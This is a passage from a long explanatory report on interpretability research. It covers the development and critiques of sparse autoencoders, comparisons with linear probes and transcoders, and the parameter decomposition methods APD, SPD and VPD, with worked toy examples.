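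The sparsity penalty may be partly responsible for such narrow features. In the toy network, a sentence about both cats and rain incurs a penalty of 0.2 if the SAE uses the two features separately, each at 1. A spare feature that points halfway between them rebuilds the same activations with a penalty of 0.1. The penalty therefore favors learning "cats and rain" as a separate feature if the pair is common enough. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that their penalty might favor narrow features too strongly, but suspected that the model uses some of them because they allow more precise predictions.

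The paper also reported that its SAEs left some of what the neurons did unexplained. Replacing the neurons' activations with the 4,096-feature SAE's reconstruction harmed the model's performance 21 percent as much as removing them altogether. With the largest SAE, the figure fell to 5.5 percent. The team could not say what share of the model's behavior it now understood.

The researchers also worried that the features might reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model had learned. To test this, they trained another SAE on the model with its parameters shuffled, and could interpret few of its features except those for single tokens. The question remains unsettled, because *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that features from random and trained models are similarly interpretable.

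Neel Nanda, who was not at Anthropic at the time, repeated the core experiment on an open one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of the features were interpretable. But more than half of all the features were very rarely active and had almost the same encoder direction, which Nanda could not interpret. Nanda released two trained SAEs and a tutorial, and larger public collections followed.

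### What scale added

The main obstacle to using SAEs on large models was the computation required. Bricken and colleagues considered a layer with 10,000 neurons and a dictionary with 100 times as many features. Each of the million features needs 10,000 numbers in the encoder and another 10,000 in the decoder, so studying that one layer takes 20 billion parameters. They noted that much of the field's agenda seemed to depend on engineering and scale, in which frontier labs have considerable expertise.

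The labs also had the staff. Anthropic (2024) estimated that the whole field of mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions, when its own team had 17 people. Anthropic also began to work out scaling laws for SAEs, which predict how results improve with more computing power.

In May 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized commercial model at the time. The largest had more than 250 times as many features as the largest SAE from 2023. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. The features included one for errors in computer code and another for the Golden Gate Bridge.

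OpenAI followed in June with an SAE of 16 million features for GPT-4, trained on activations from 40 billion tokens. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) replaced the sparsity penalty with a direct limit, which keeps the k largest features and sets the rest to zero. In the rain example with k = 1, training no longer pushes the value down from 1 to 0.95, because there is no penalty to reduce. Makhzani and Frey introduced this limit in 2013.

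These projects showed that SAEs could work on large commercial models, which no outsider could have tested. They changed the method less. A member of the Cunningham team wrote in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that Anthropic's design was almost identical to what both groups had used eight months earlier. Two problems also remained at the larger scale. The same commenter judged from a graph that more than 90 percent of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activations had little to do with the bridge, and doubted that SAEs could find a particular feature on request.

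### Whose idea was it?

Universities worked on these methods first. In the 1990s, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse coding to explain how the visual cortex might represent images. Arora and colleagues later suggested that a language system's vector for an ambiguous word is a superposition of vectors for its meanings. This was the earliest reference to superposition in artificial networks that Elhage and colleagues knew of. Subramanian and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors. In 2021, Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun applied dictionary learning to a 12-layer language model. According to Bricken and colleagues, however, they looked for fewer features than the model had dimensions, and a dictionary that small cannot separate features that outnumber the dimensions.

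Anthropic also has a claim, because it had proposed sparse coding as a response to superposition three months before Conjecture's report. In a comment on that report, Tristan Hume, a co-author of the toy-model paper, said that Anthropic had recently been working on "very similar things", also with autoencoders. Anthropic's artificial data had been simpler than Conjecture's, without correlated or unusually common features.

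The two efforts were partly connected even then. Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's 2023 paper, commented on a draft of Conjecture's report, and Conjecture tested a related technique from his earlier work.

Conjecture still seems to have influenced Anthropic's choice of method. In *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Anthropic was weighing SAEs against classical dictionary learning, which searches harder for the best combination of features. It feared that the classical methods might solve a subtly different problem from the one it cared about. A later explanation was that they might find features the model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as simple as a layer of the model. These concerns favored SAEs, the setup Conjecture had explored, but Anthropic had found them more fragile. By October it had chosen SAEs, and Bricken and colleagues credited Sharkey's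 team for focusing on the approach while Anthropic was still exploring several.

The independent groups were therefore early to show that a very simple version of the idea worked, though they did not originate it. Cunningham and colleagues also published first on real language models with several layers, and Bricken and colleagues said such results made them more confident their findings would carry over to larger models. A member of the Cunningham team wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that both groups had followed Conjecture's lead, but did not know how directly Anthropic had done so.

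Sharkey himself estimates that Conjecture's report saved the research program between 0.1 and 4 months. That seems about right, since Anthropic was already testing the method, and it is a respectable contribution for a report that Conjecture described as preliminary and incomplete.

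## Who showed the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders

Most of the results that now limit what researchers claim for SAEs appeared between September 2024 and March 2025. Small groups, universities and a frontier lab all published damaging findings, some of them jointly. The frontier lab did so even though such labs had put far more money into the method than independent organizations had.

### Features with gaps

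In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for its small open model Gemma-2-2B. They found a feature that activated on most tokens that begin with S but failed to activate on "short", where a feature for variants of that word activated instead. They named this problem feature absorption, because the specific feature had absorbed part of the general one.

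The cause is the sparsity penalty, which also favors combined features such as "cats and rain". Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are directions at right angles, each present at strength 1, and that the penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the feature values. Two dictionaries, each with two features, can both rebuild the activations perfectly:

| Word | Intended dictionary | Penalty | Absorbing dictionary | Penalty |
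|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" | "Starts with S" at 1 | 0.1 | "Starts with S" at 1 | 0.1 |
| "short" | "Starts with S" at 1 and "short" at 1 | 0.2 | Combined feature at 1.41 | 0.141 |

The combined feature points halfway between the two directions. Training favors the absorbing dictionary because its penalty is lower, and the SAE does not need a separate direction for "short" because the word always starts with S.

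Chanin and colleagues found the same effect in artificial data with four features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside a more common feature, the SAE's latent for the common feature stayed inactive whenever the rarer one was present.

They also checked that the "short" feature in Gemma carried the missing information. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the S direction as the main feature's was, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing it affected the model's ability to name the first letter much more than removing any other feature did. When they first deleted the S component from its direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

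Chanin and colleagues found feature absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and larger and sparser SAEs had more of it. Their count is probably too low because it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed part. Anthropic and others had already noticed that features miss many of the examples they should cover, and Chanin's team identified absorption as a cause.

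An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a feature to detect something like deception or bias. Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, and those texts don't show the cases where the concept is present but the feature is inactive.

Later designs, such as Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, have reduced absorption without eliminating it. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Livermore, a US government laboratory, trained Matryoshka SAEs on text in which they had replaced 30 percent of the tokens with "...", so that words occurred together less predictably (*Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*). On Gemma-2-2B, this raised the sparsest SAE's score for avoiding absorption from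 90.8 to 94.6 but slightly lowered the scores of the two least sparse ones.

### Different random starts

SAE training starts from random numbers. If two successful dictionaries should agree, as Conjecture's team had suggested, the choice of numbers shouldn't matter much.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose of EleutherAI tested whether two SAEs trained on the same data learn the same features. They trained both SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs saw the same text in the same order and differed only in their random initialization. Paulo and Belrose then paired the features of the two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7,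 where 1 means identical directions.

Only 42 percent of the features were shared. In SAEs with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, 30 percent were shared. Even among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35 percent of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the others.

Many of the features that the two SAEs did not share were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer, often foreign, words. A single SAE evidently misses meaningful features that another training run would learn.

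Longer training increased the overlap, and SAEs with the older sparsity penalty agreed more than those that keep only the k largest features. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90 percent overlap, but with smaller dictionaries and the older design. Larger dictionaries agreed less, which weakens the hope that scale would eventually produce a complete list of a model's features. Paulo and Belrose recommended treating a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the activations.

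A later result makes the disagreement look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The others mostly respond to rare surface patterns and have little individual effect. These unstable features also seem to reflect something real. For example, two SAEs may learn different pairs of features whose directions span the same plane.

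### Imitating a layer instead

EleutherAI also argued in January 2025 that researchers were often training the wrong thing. An SAE rebuilds a layer's output from that same output. A transcoder predicts the output from the layer's input, so it has to imitate what the layer does. Anthropic researchers were among those who had proposed transcoders, and others had tested them in 2024. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared the two and added a variant called the skip transcoder:

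f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + Sx + b₂

Here x is the input to a block of neurons, and TopK keeps the k largest features. The extra term Sx adds a linear function of the input directly to the output, so the features only have to reconstruct what remains.

To score interpretability, a language model again described each feature, but it then had to judge from the description whether the highlighted tokens in a passage were ones that had activated the feature. Guessing would give about 50 percent. With 32 active features on Pythia-160M, the results were:

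| Method | Correct judgments | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 74.6% | 1.10% |
| Transcoder | 85.4% | 1.23% |
| Skip transcoder | 86.4% | 0.73% |

The last column shows how much worse the model predicts text when the substitute replaces the real output. Skip transcoders also did better than SAEs on three larger models, although the gap in correct judgments narrowed to about 4 points on Gemma 2 2B. Part of the gain has a drawback, because the linear term is not split into features and Paulo and colleagues did not analyze it. Transcoders also did not reduce absorption.

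*Sparse Transformer* (2026) supports the main result with a network built so that its true features are known. Transcoders scored better than the SAE on every measure in every setting, even though the SAE had the easier task. Its input was the same output it had to rebuild, and it could have learned the correct dictionary.

### Scores that mislead

Anthropic's test with shuffled parameters had supported the idea that easily described SAE features reveal what a model has learned, but the test used a one-layer model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), a group at the University of Bristol, then tried a wider range of models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random parameters. As a control, they also fed one model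 random noise in place of each token.

For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models, so this result is compatible with Anthropic's.

Random networks may score well because language is already sparse. Most words are absent from any given sentence, and a random network can preserve that pattern. Its features therefore tend to respond to a single token, such as "trainers" or "papers", which makes them easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, and some of these features were still easy to describe. Heap and colleagues stressed that they had not shown SAEs to be useless on trained models. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*,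 and the new title attributes the problem to the scores rather than the SAEs.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can also reconstruct data well while missing most of its features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data with known features and found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of them, despite explaining about 71 percent of the variance. Conjecture's SAEs had recovered almost all the features in a different artificial dataset, so success on one such test is weak evidence of success on another.

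Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) therefore assembled a broader set of tests in *SAEBench*. Its eight measures cover reconstruction, interpretability, the detection of known concepts, and how cleanly features separate one concept from another. Chanin helped add a test for absorption. Karvonen and colleagues found that improvements in reconstruction and sparsity did not reliably lead to better results on the more practical tests. Other researchers can use SAEBench to check whether a new design has fixed an old problem.

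An SAE's average interpretability can also hide bad features. If thousands of features each responded to one pair of tokens and a handful of incomprehensible features did nearly all the reconstruction, the average would still be excellent. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) at Purdue University evaluated hundreds of real SAEs and found a tendency in this direction. The features that accounted for the largest share of the activity were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest.

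### Losing to a simpler method

The most influential criticism was about how useful SAEs are. The standard tool for detecting a concept, such as harmful intent, in a model's activations is a linear probe. Researchers collect labeled examples and find the weighted sum of activations that best separates those with the concept from those without it. An SAE probe uses SAE features, often only a few, instead of raw activations. Many researchers hoped that such a probe would ignore irrelevant patterns and so work better in unfamiliar situations.

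Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They made the task harder, for example by providing few training examples or adding wrong labels. SAE probes won on some datasets, but adding them to a combination of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

SAEs helped expose flawed data, but simpler methods found similar flaws. One SAE feature predicted whether sentences were grammatical about as accurately as a standard dataset's own labels, because so many of the labels were wrong. In *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team described its results as "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier post.

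DeepMind's interpretability team reported its own test in March 2025, in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). The team trained probes on 4,046 examples to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, then tried them on 3,850 examples from other datasets. These included new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Some examples only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

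The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new examples, where 1 means it ranks every harmful request above every harmless one and 0.5 is guessing. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new examples, the opposite of what the team had expected. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs had also lost relevant information, since a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activations scored 0.048 lower on the new examples.

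The test was slightly biased against SAEs, because the linear probe benefited from a correction that an SAE had helped the team make. An SAE feature for question marks had led them to notice that only the harmless training examples contained questions.

DeepMind's team decided to give SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had overinvested in it. The team would not have made this decision on the probe results alone. Other groups had reported disappointing results on removing knowledge from models and steering their behavior, and Apollo Research had found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. But Anthropic had found SAE probes slightly better at detecting misuse of biology.

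Samuel Marks of Anthropic replied that the experiment was not a good test of SAEs, because even a perfect SAE might lose to a linear probe. He saw no strong reason to expect a classifier built from a few concepts to generalize better. He thought the result should count against interpretability more generally, in a setting where it had never been likely to help. A member of the DeepMind team answered that harmful intent is a concept people care about, and that a large gap between probes and SAEs suggests SAEs have failed to find the right concepts.

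Another commenter pointed out that a model's concept of harm may differ slightly from that of the people who labeled the data. If so, an SAE that had found the model's own concept would do worse on their labels. The commenter proposed testing whether SAEs can predict the model's behavior, for example whether it will refuse a request. That would better test whether features explain the model. But the DeepMind test is more relevant to someone who needs a working detector, and the linear probe is the better choice for them.

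### Doubts about the whole program

Some critics at nonprofits questioned interpretability research more broadly, not only SAEs. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, from a French AI safety group, argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that using interpretability to detect deception was out of reach and that preventing deception by other means seemed more workable. Segerie also thought too many junior researchers were choosing the subject.

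Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott of the Center for AI Safety argued more broadly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that AI models, like other complex systems, may be impossible to reduce to mechanisms a person can follow. They cited DeepMind's decision as a sign of trouble. They preferred to study large-scale patterns in a model's activations. Hendrycks had helped develop a method of this kind, so they were partly arguing for a rival approach.

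These arguments, including those from absorption and the dependence on random starts, are strongest against the hope that researchers could list every feature in a model and so rule out dangerous ones. Marks accepted that people who had relied on listing every feature should change their minds, but argued that exhaustive and exact explanations might not be much more useful than rough ones. On this view, if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough versions should be useful already.

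Marks's example was a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies but relies on their gender. With SAE features, a researcher can remove the influence of gender without any data that separates it from profession. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks conceded that this weakened the evidence, but maintained that harder cases would have no such shortcut. Another participant doubted that such cases would arise in practice if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

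Another reply was that simple methods answer many questions about today's models but may not do so for future ones. This is plausible, but it means that interpretability's main benefits are still to come. Segerie, Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that interpretability had produced few practical results, although that does not show that AI models cannot be explained.

### Where SAEs stand in 2026

Research on SAEs has continued despite these results. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a University of Luxembourg survey of 138 studies, separates four claims that researchers often treat as one: that an SAE has recovered the right features, that people can understand them, that the model uses them, and that they are useful for some task. Evidence for one of these claims may provide little support for the others.

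SAEs still often do worse than simpler methods when the goal is known in advance. In one comparison reviewed by Lamsiyah and colleagues, researchers tried to make a Llama model answer in a chosen language. Adding the average difference between activations for different languages scored 84.5, while the same approach with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

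Steering with SAE features can also have side effects. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) strengthened features connected with refusal. The model resisted jailbreaks better but did worse on a range of ordinary tasks, even on safe prompts.

It is also unclear how many features have a simple meaning. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) of Peking University looked for features that promote a coherent group of tokens, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezer". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models qualified. This figure depends on the thresholds they chose, and a feature that fails the test can still do something useful, such as directing a later layer's attention. The features that passed did have the expected effects. In 88 to 100 percent of cases across the layers tested in Gemma-2-9B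 and a Llama model, removing one changed the score of its main token more than removing a comparable feature did.

Researchers still use SAEs as exploratory tools, a much smaller role than many people had in mind for them in 2023. When researchers don't know what to look for, they can use an SAE to form hypotheses about what a model might be doing, then test them by other means. DeepMind's team expected SAEs to remain useful for investigating mysterious failures.

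### Who found the problems

The main findings came from the following organizations:

| Study | Date | Organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues on absorption | September 2024 | LASR Labs (a London research program), University College London, Decode Research |
| Paulo and Belrose on random starts | January 2025 | EleutherAI |
| Paulo and colleagues on transcoders | January 2025 | EleutherAI |
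| Heap and colleagues on random networks | 2025 | University of Bristol |
| Kantamneni and colleagues on probes | February 2025 | MIT and Google DeepMind, through MATS |
| *SAEBench* | March 2025 | Mixed, including Decode Research and Google DeepMind |
| Smith and colleagues on harmful requests | March 2025 | Google DeepMind |

Independent organizations and their collaborators did much of the work on faults within the SAEs themselves, and *A is for Absorption* came a few months before most of the other studies. But other groups criticized SAEs too, and DeepMind's report probably did more to change people's minds, because the team was criticizing a method in which it had invested heavily.

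The studies are also less independent of each other than they appear in the table. Neel Nanda, who by then worked at DeepMind, helped supervise SAEBench and co-authored both probing studies. The agreement between those two studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

Open releases may have mattered more than the type of organization. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in SAEs DeepMind had made public. The Bristol group used EleutherAI's models and adapted its code for training SAEs and scoring features. Outsiders could not run the same tests on the SAEs Anthropic trained for Claude 3 Sonnet because they had no access to the model's activations.

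## Apollo Research and Goodfire: decomposing a model's parameters

Between January 2025 and May 2026, a small team that started at Apollo Research and later moved to Goodfire developed parameter decomposition, a way to take apart a model's parameters, which determine what it will compute on any input. SAEs and transcoders instead describe what a model computes on particular inputs. Parameter decomposition is probably the clearest case of an interpretability method developed outside frontier labs and universities. The first paper had five authors, all at Apollo. The 2026 paper had eight, of whom four were at Goodfire, three were at MATS and one was independent.

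The team included Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun, two of the three researchers behind Conjecture's 2022 report on SAEs. By 2025 they doubted that approach. Apollo Research wrote in its announcement of the first paper that splitting activations into features layer by layer, and then connecting the features into circuits, "may not be the way to go". Its reasons included feature absorption, large reconstruction errors and the lack of a clear account of how features are arranged.

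### A first method that was too expensive

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that, on any one input, a network uses only some of what it has learned. Suppose a model has learned that the sky is blue. The parameters that store this fact may be spread across many neurons in several layers, but removing the fact should change the output only on inputs where the model uses it.

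Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), splits a network's parameters into parts that add up to the original values. The parts can overlap, so a parameter of 0.7 might consist of 0.5 from one part and 0.2 from another. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part influenced the output. It then runs the network with only the k most influential parts and adjusts them until the output matches the original network's. A penalty favors parts that are simple and involve few layers.

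APD gave good results on three toy networks, including the model of superposition from Anthropic and Harvard, but it did not scale. Five months later, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) explained why. Each part was as large as the whole network, so 10,000 parts would take as much memory as 10,000 copies of the model. Researchers also had to choose k, the number of parts active at once, in advance. Nobody knows how many mechanisms a real model uses at once, and APD worked only for a narrow range of k. APD also used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered, and gradients are often a poor guide to what would happen if a part were removed.

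### Smaller parts and random removals

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) dealt with the memory problem by using much smaller parts. It splits each weight matrix (a grid of parameters, such as W in the toy network) into a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. The row determines what the part reads from its input, and the column determines what it writes to the output. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million parameters, but a rank-one part of it needs only 3,840 numbers.

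In the toy network for cats, rain and money, the natural parts of W are its three columns. The rain part reads the rain input and writes −0.5 to neuron 1 and 0.87 to neuron 2, so the network needs it only when a sentence mentions rain. SPD can find more parts than a matrix has rows or columns, which is necessary if the network stores features in superposition.

SPD also replaced k and the gradients. Small helper networks learn to predict an importance g for each part on each input, from 0 (unneeded) to 1 (essential). SPD then tests the predictions by multiplying each part by a strength m:

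m = g + (1 − g)r

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential part always keeps its full strength, an unneeded part can have any strength from zero to full, and a part with an importance of 0.95 loses at most 5 percent. Training adjusts the parts and the importance predictions so that the output stays the same when parts are weakened or removed. A penalty also pushes the importances toward zero.

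SPD recovered the expected parts of the toy networks more accurately than APD, whose parts had been about 10 percent too small in the superposition model. It also handled a three-layer network, although APD had struggled with more than two layers. The two methods gave conflicting results for a toy network with 50 neurons that had learned to compute 100 simple functions. APD had split the network's output matrix into about 100 parts, one for each function, while SPD identified it as a single block. The team concluded that APD's result had been wrong because of a badly chosen k. They had been unsure which result to expect, so even a toy network does not always provide a reliable test of a method.

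The team also drew on outside ideas. SPD is based partly on singular learning theory, which Timaeus studies, and Michael Matena and Colin Raffel had already decomposed models' parameters with a different statistical method. Most of the work on SPD took place at Apollo, but its three authors were at Goodfire when it appeared.

### Four requirements and a matrix worked by hand

SPD's random removals proved too weak a test for language models. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Goodfire published in May 2026, therefore adds an optimizer that looks for the most damaging removals. It has four requirements:

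1. The parts add up to the original parameters.
2. The model needs as few parts as possible on any one input.
3. Removing the unneeded parts, fully or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each part is as simple as possible.

A small example shows why the third requirement matters. Suppose the toy network contains an extra matrix, (1, 0; 0, 1), that passes on both neuron values unchanged. The semicolon separates the two rows. An obvious way to split it is

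(1, 0; 0, 1) = (1, 0; 0, 0) + (0, 0; 0, 1)

with one part for each neuron. A sentence about cats needs only the part for neuron 1, because neuron 2 is at zero. Sentences about rain or money need both parts.

Another split appears to need fewer parts, because it gives each concept its own:

| Part | Matrix |
|---|---|
| Cats | 1, 0; 0, 0 |
| Rain | 0.25, −0.43; −0.43, 0.75 |
| Money | 0.25, 0.43; 0.43, 0.75 |
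| Correction for neuron 1 | −0.5, 0; 0, 0 |
| Correction for neuron 2 | 0, 0; 0, −0.5 |

These five matrices also have rank one and add up to the original. The rain part leaves the values for rain, −0.5 and 0.87, unchanged, so every sentence about a single concept seems to need only one part. But the original matrix treats rain the same as everything else. The concept parts merely fit the data, much as a larger SAE splits one feature into many narrow ones.

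For a sentence about cats, the correct output is (1, 0), and only the cats part counts as needed. The correction for neuron 2 has no effect here, because that neuron is at zero. The other three parts should make no difference either, whether present or absent:

| Unneeded parts left in | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1, 0 |
| Rain | 1.25, −0.43 |
| Money | 1.25, 0.43 |
| Rain and money | 1.5, 0 |
| Correction for neuron 1 | 0.5, 0 |
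| Rain, money and correction for neuron 1 | 1, 0 |

The output is right only if all three are absent or all three are present. Every other combination gives an error of 0.5. Removing all the unneeded parts at once would not reveal these errors. The obvious split passes because the part for neuron 2 contributes nothing to a sentence about cats at any strength.

Random removals would reveal the problem here but understate it. If each unneeded part has a random strength between 0 and 1, the squared error averages 0.0625, compared with 0.25 for the worst combinations. The gap widens as the number of parts grows. Suppose a model has 100 unneeded parts, half of which add 0.1 to an output and half of which subtract 0.1. With random strengths, the typical error is about 0.29, but an adversary that keeps all the additions and removes all the subtractions produces an error of 5.

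VPD uses an optimizer as an adversary during training. The optimizer repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the unneeded parts to make the output as wrong as possible, and the decomposition has to improve in response. Redwood had also considered using adversaries for causal scrubbing.

A rank-one part can still combine two unrelated jobs, so VPD also makes the fourth requirement stricter by adding a penalty that grows faster than the number of times the model needs a part. Ignoring constant factors, the penalty for a part needed 8 times in a batch of text is 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25.4. The total for two parts needed 4 times each is only about 18.6, so training favors separating the jobs.

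### Results on a small language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small. VPD could split the model's 24 weight matrices (excluding those that convert tokens to and from numbers) into as many as 38,912 parts, but it used only about 10,000. The model needed an average of 205 of these parts per token, or 2.1 percent.

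The team measured how well the parts reproduce the model's predictions. The last column gives the share of the original training after which the model itself had the same loss:

| What runs | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed parts only | 2.94 | 12% |

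The parts that supposedly explain an output therefore perform like a model with much less training. OpenAI's largest SAE for GPT-4 scored 10 percent on the same measure while replacing only one layer, but the two models are too different to compare closely.

The comparison with transcoders is more informative, because the team trained them on the same model. When each transcoder learned to imitate its own layer, as is usual, VPD predicted text better for a given number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. But VPD is trained on the model's final output, which gives it an advantage on this test. When the team trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer had a consistent lead.

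These retrained transcoders had a different weakness. The team trained some on activations from the original model, and others on activations that already contained errors from the transcoders in earlier layers. Each kind worked well only under the conditions it had trained in. The table shows how much the loss rose when the substitutes replaced all four blocks of neurons:

| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with errors |
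|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Some of the transcoders had evidently learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of imitating their own layers. VPD was less accurate than the best transcoders but far more stable, which matters for predicting what happens when part of a model changes.

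VPD also avoided feature splitting. When the team varied the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the figure above), while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size. In the smaller of two per-layer transcoder dictionaries, 57 percent of the features matched more than one feature in the larger dictionary, compared with 2.7 percent for VPD.

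VPD's results still depend on the random start. Across training runs, the best matches for its parts had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28. The directions that the parts read and write matched better, at about 0.5, but ordinary per-layer transcoders reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggested that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, VPD's parts are one useful description of the network among many, much as Paulo and Belrose concluded about SAE dictionaries.

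### Attention across several heads

Redwood's account of GPT-2 small treated each attention head as a unit with its own function, while VPD can find parts that span several heads. How strongly a head attends to an earlier token depends on a query computed from the current token and a key computed from the earlier one. VPD splits the matrices that produce the queries and keys into parts, so researchers can see which pairs of parts cause a head to attend to a particular token.

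The second layer of the model has a head that mostly attends to the previous token. In the VPD decomposition, one query part and one key part, both needed on more than 96 percent of tokens, produce this behavior in several heads at once. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. The heads seem to carry different information forward, so using several may let the model move more information than one head could.

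Another query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". Together with two key parts, it detects phrases like "it is" and "there are", though it sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. These are only a few examples from one layer, but they suggest that treating whole heads as the units of a circuit can divide a model in the wrong places.

### Explanations that look too simple

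After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that could produce this answer with all the others removed, and found six. With only those six left, the probability rose to 0.895. Four of them carry information about the princess's gender, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. But when an adversary chose which of the other parts to leave in, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005.

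When the team also required the explanation to hold up under adversarial removals, it grew to 150 parts. Even then, an adversary could lower the probability to 0.443. The same two pathways still made the largest contributions, so the six parts were a real piece of the computation, but they left out whatever normally keeps other words from becoming the top prediction. The team did not try to explain all 150 parts.

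Bushnaq and colleagues think that many published circuits have the same flaw, because researchers usually test a circuit by removing everything else at once. Redwood's simpler circuit for GPT-2 small had a similar problem. The 150 parts for a single word also show how far researchers are from fully explaining even a small model.

### Editing emoticons by hand

If a part does only one job, changing it should change only that job. The team found several parts that are active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but barely active on colons elsewhere. They left the input that one of these parts responds to unchanged and replaced its output direction with the direction for the letter "o". Without further training, the edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

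For comparison, the team trained small additions to the same matrix to make the same change. With only 10 examples, the trained version disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* presents the edit as evidence that VPD "identifies real computational machinery within models". The paper is more cautious and says that the team deliberately picked an easy case. The edit shows that the chosen part is closely tied to emoticons, but not that manual edits are better than training when examples are available.

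### Can it scale?

*Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about", but the largest model the team had fully decomposed was still tiny by commercial standards. The helper network that predicts which parts are needed has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Training also requires running the model repeatedly to find which removals are damaging.

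Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, describe scaling parameter decomposition as costly and risky because it needs vast computing power. They propose finding only the parts of a model that handle chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large remainder. They used this method to extract a smaller model that handles only CSS, a language for styling web pages. This is a sensible compromise for investigating a known behavior, but it gives up the complete list of mechanisms that made the original idea attractive.

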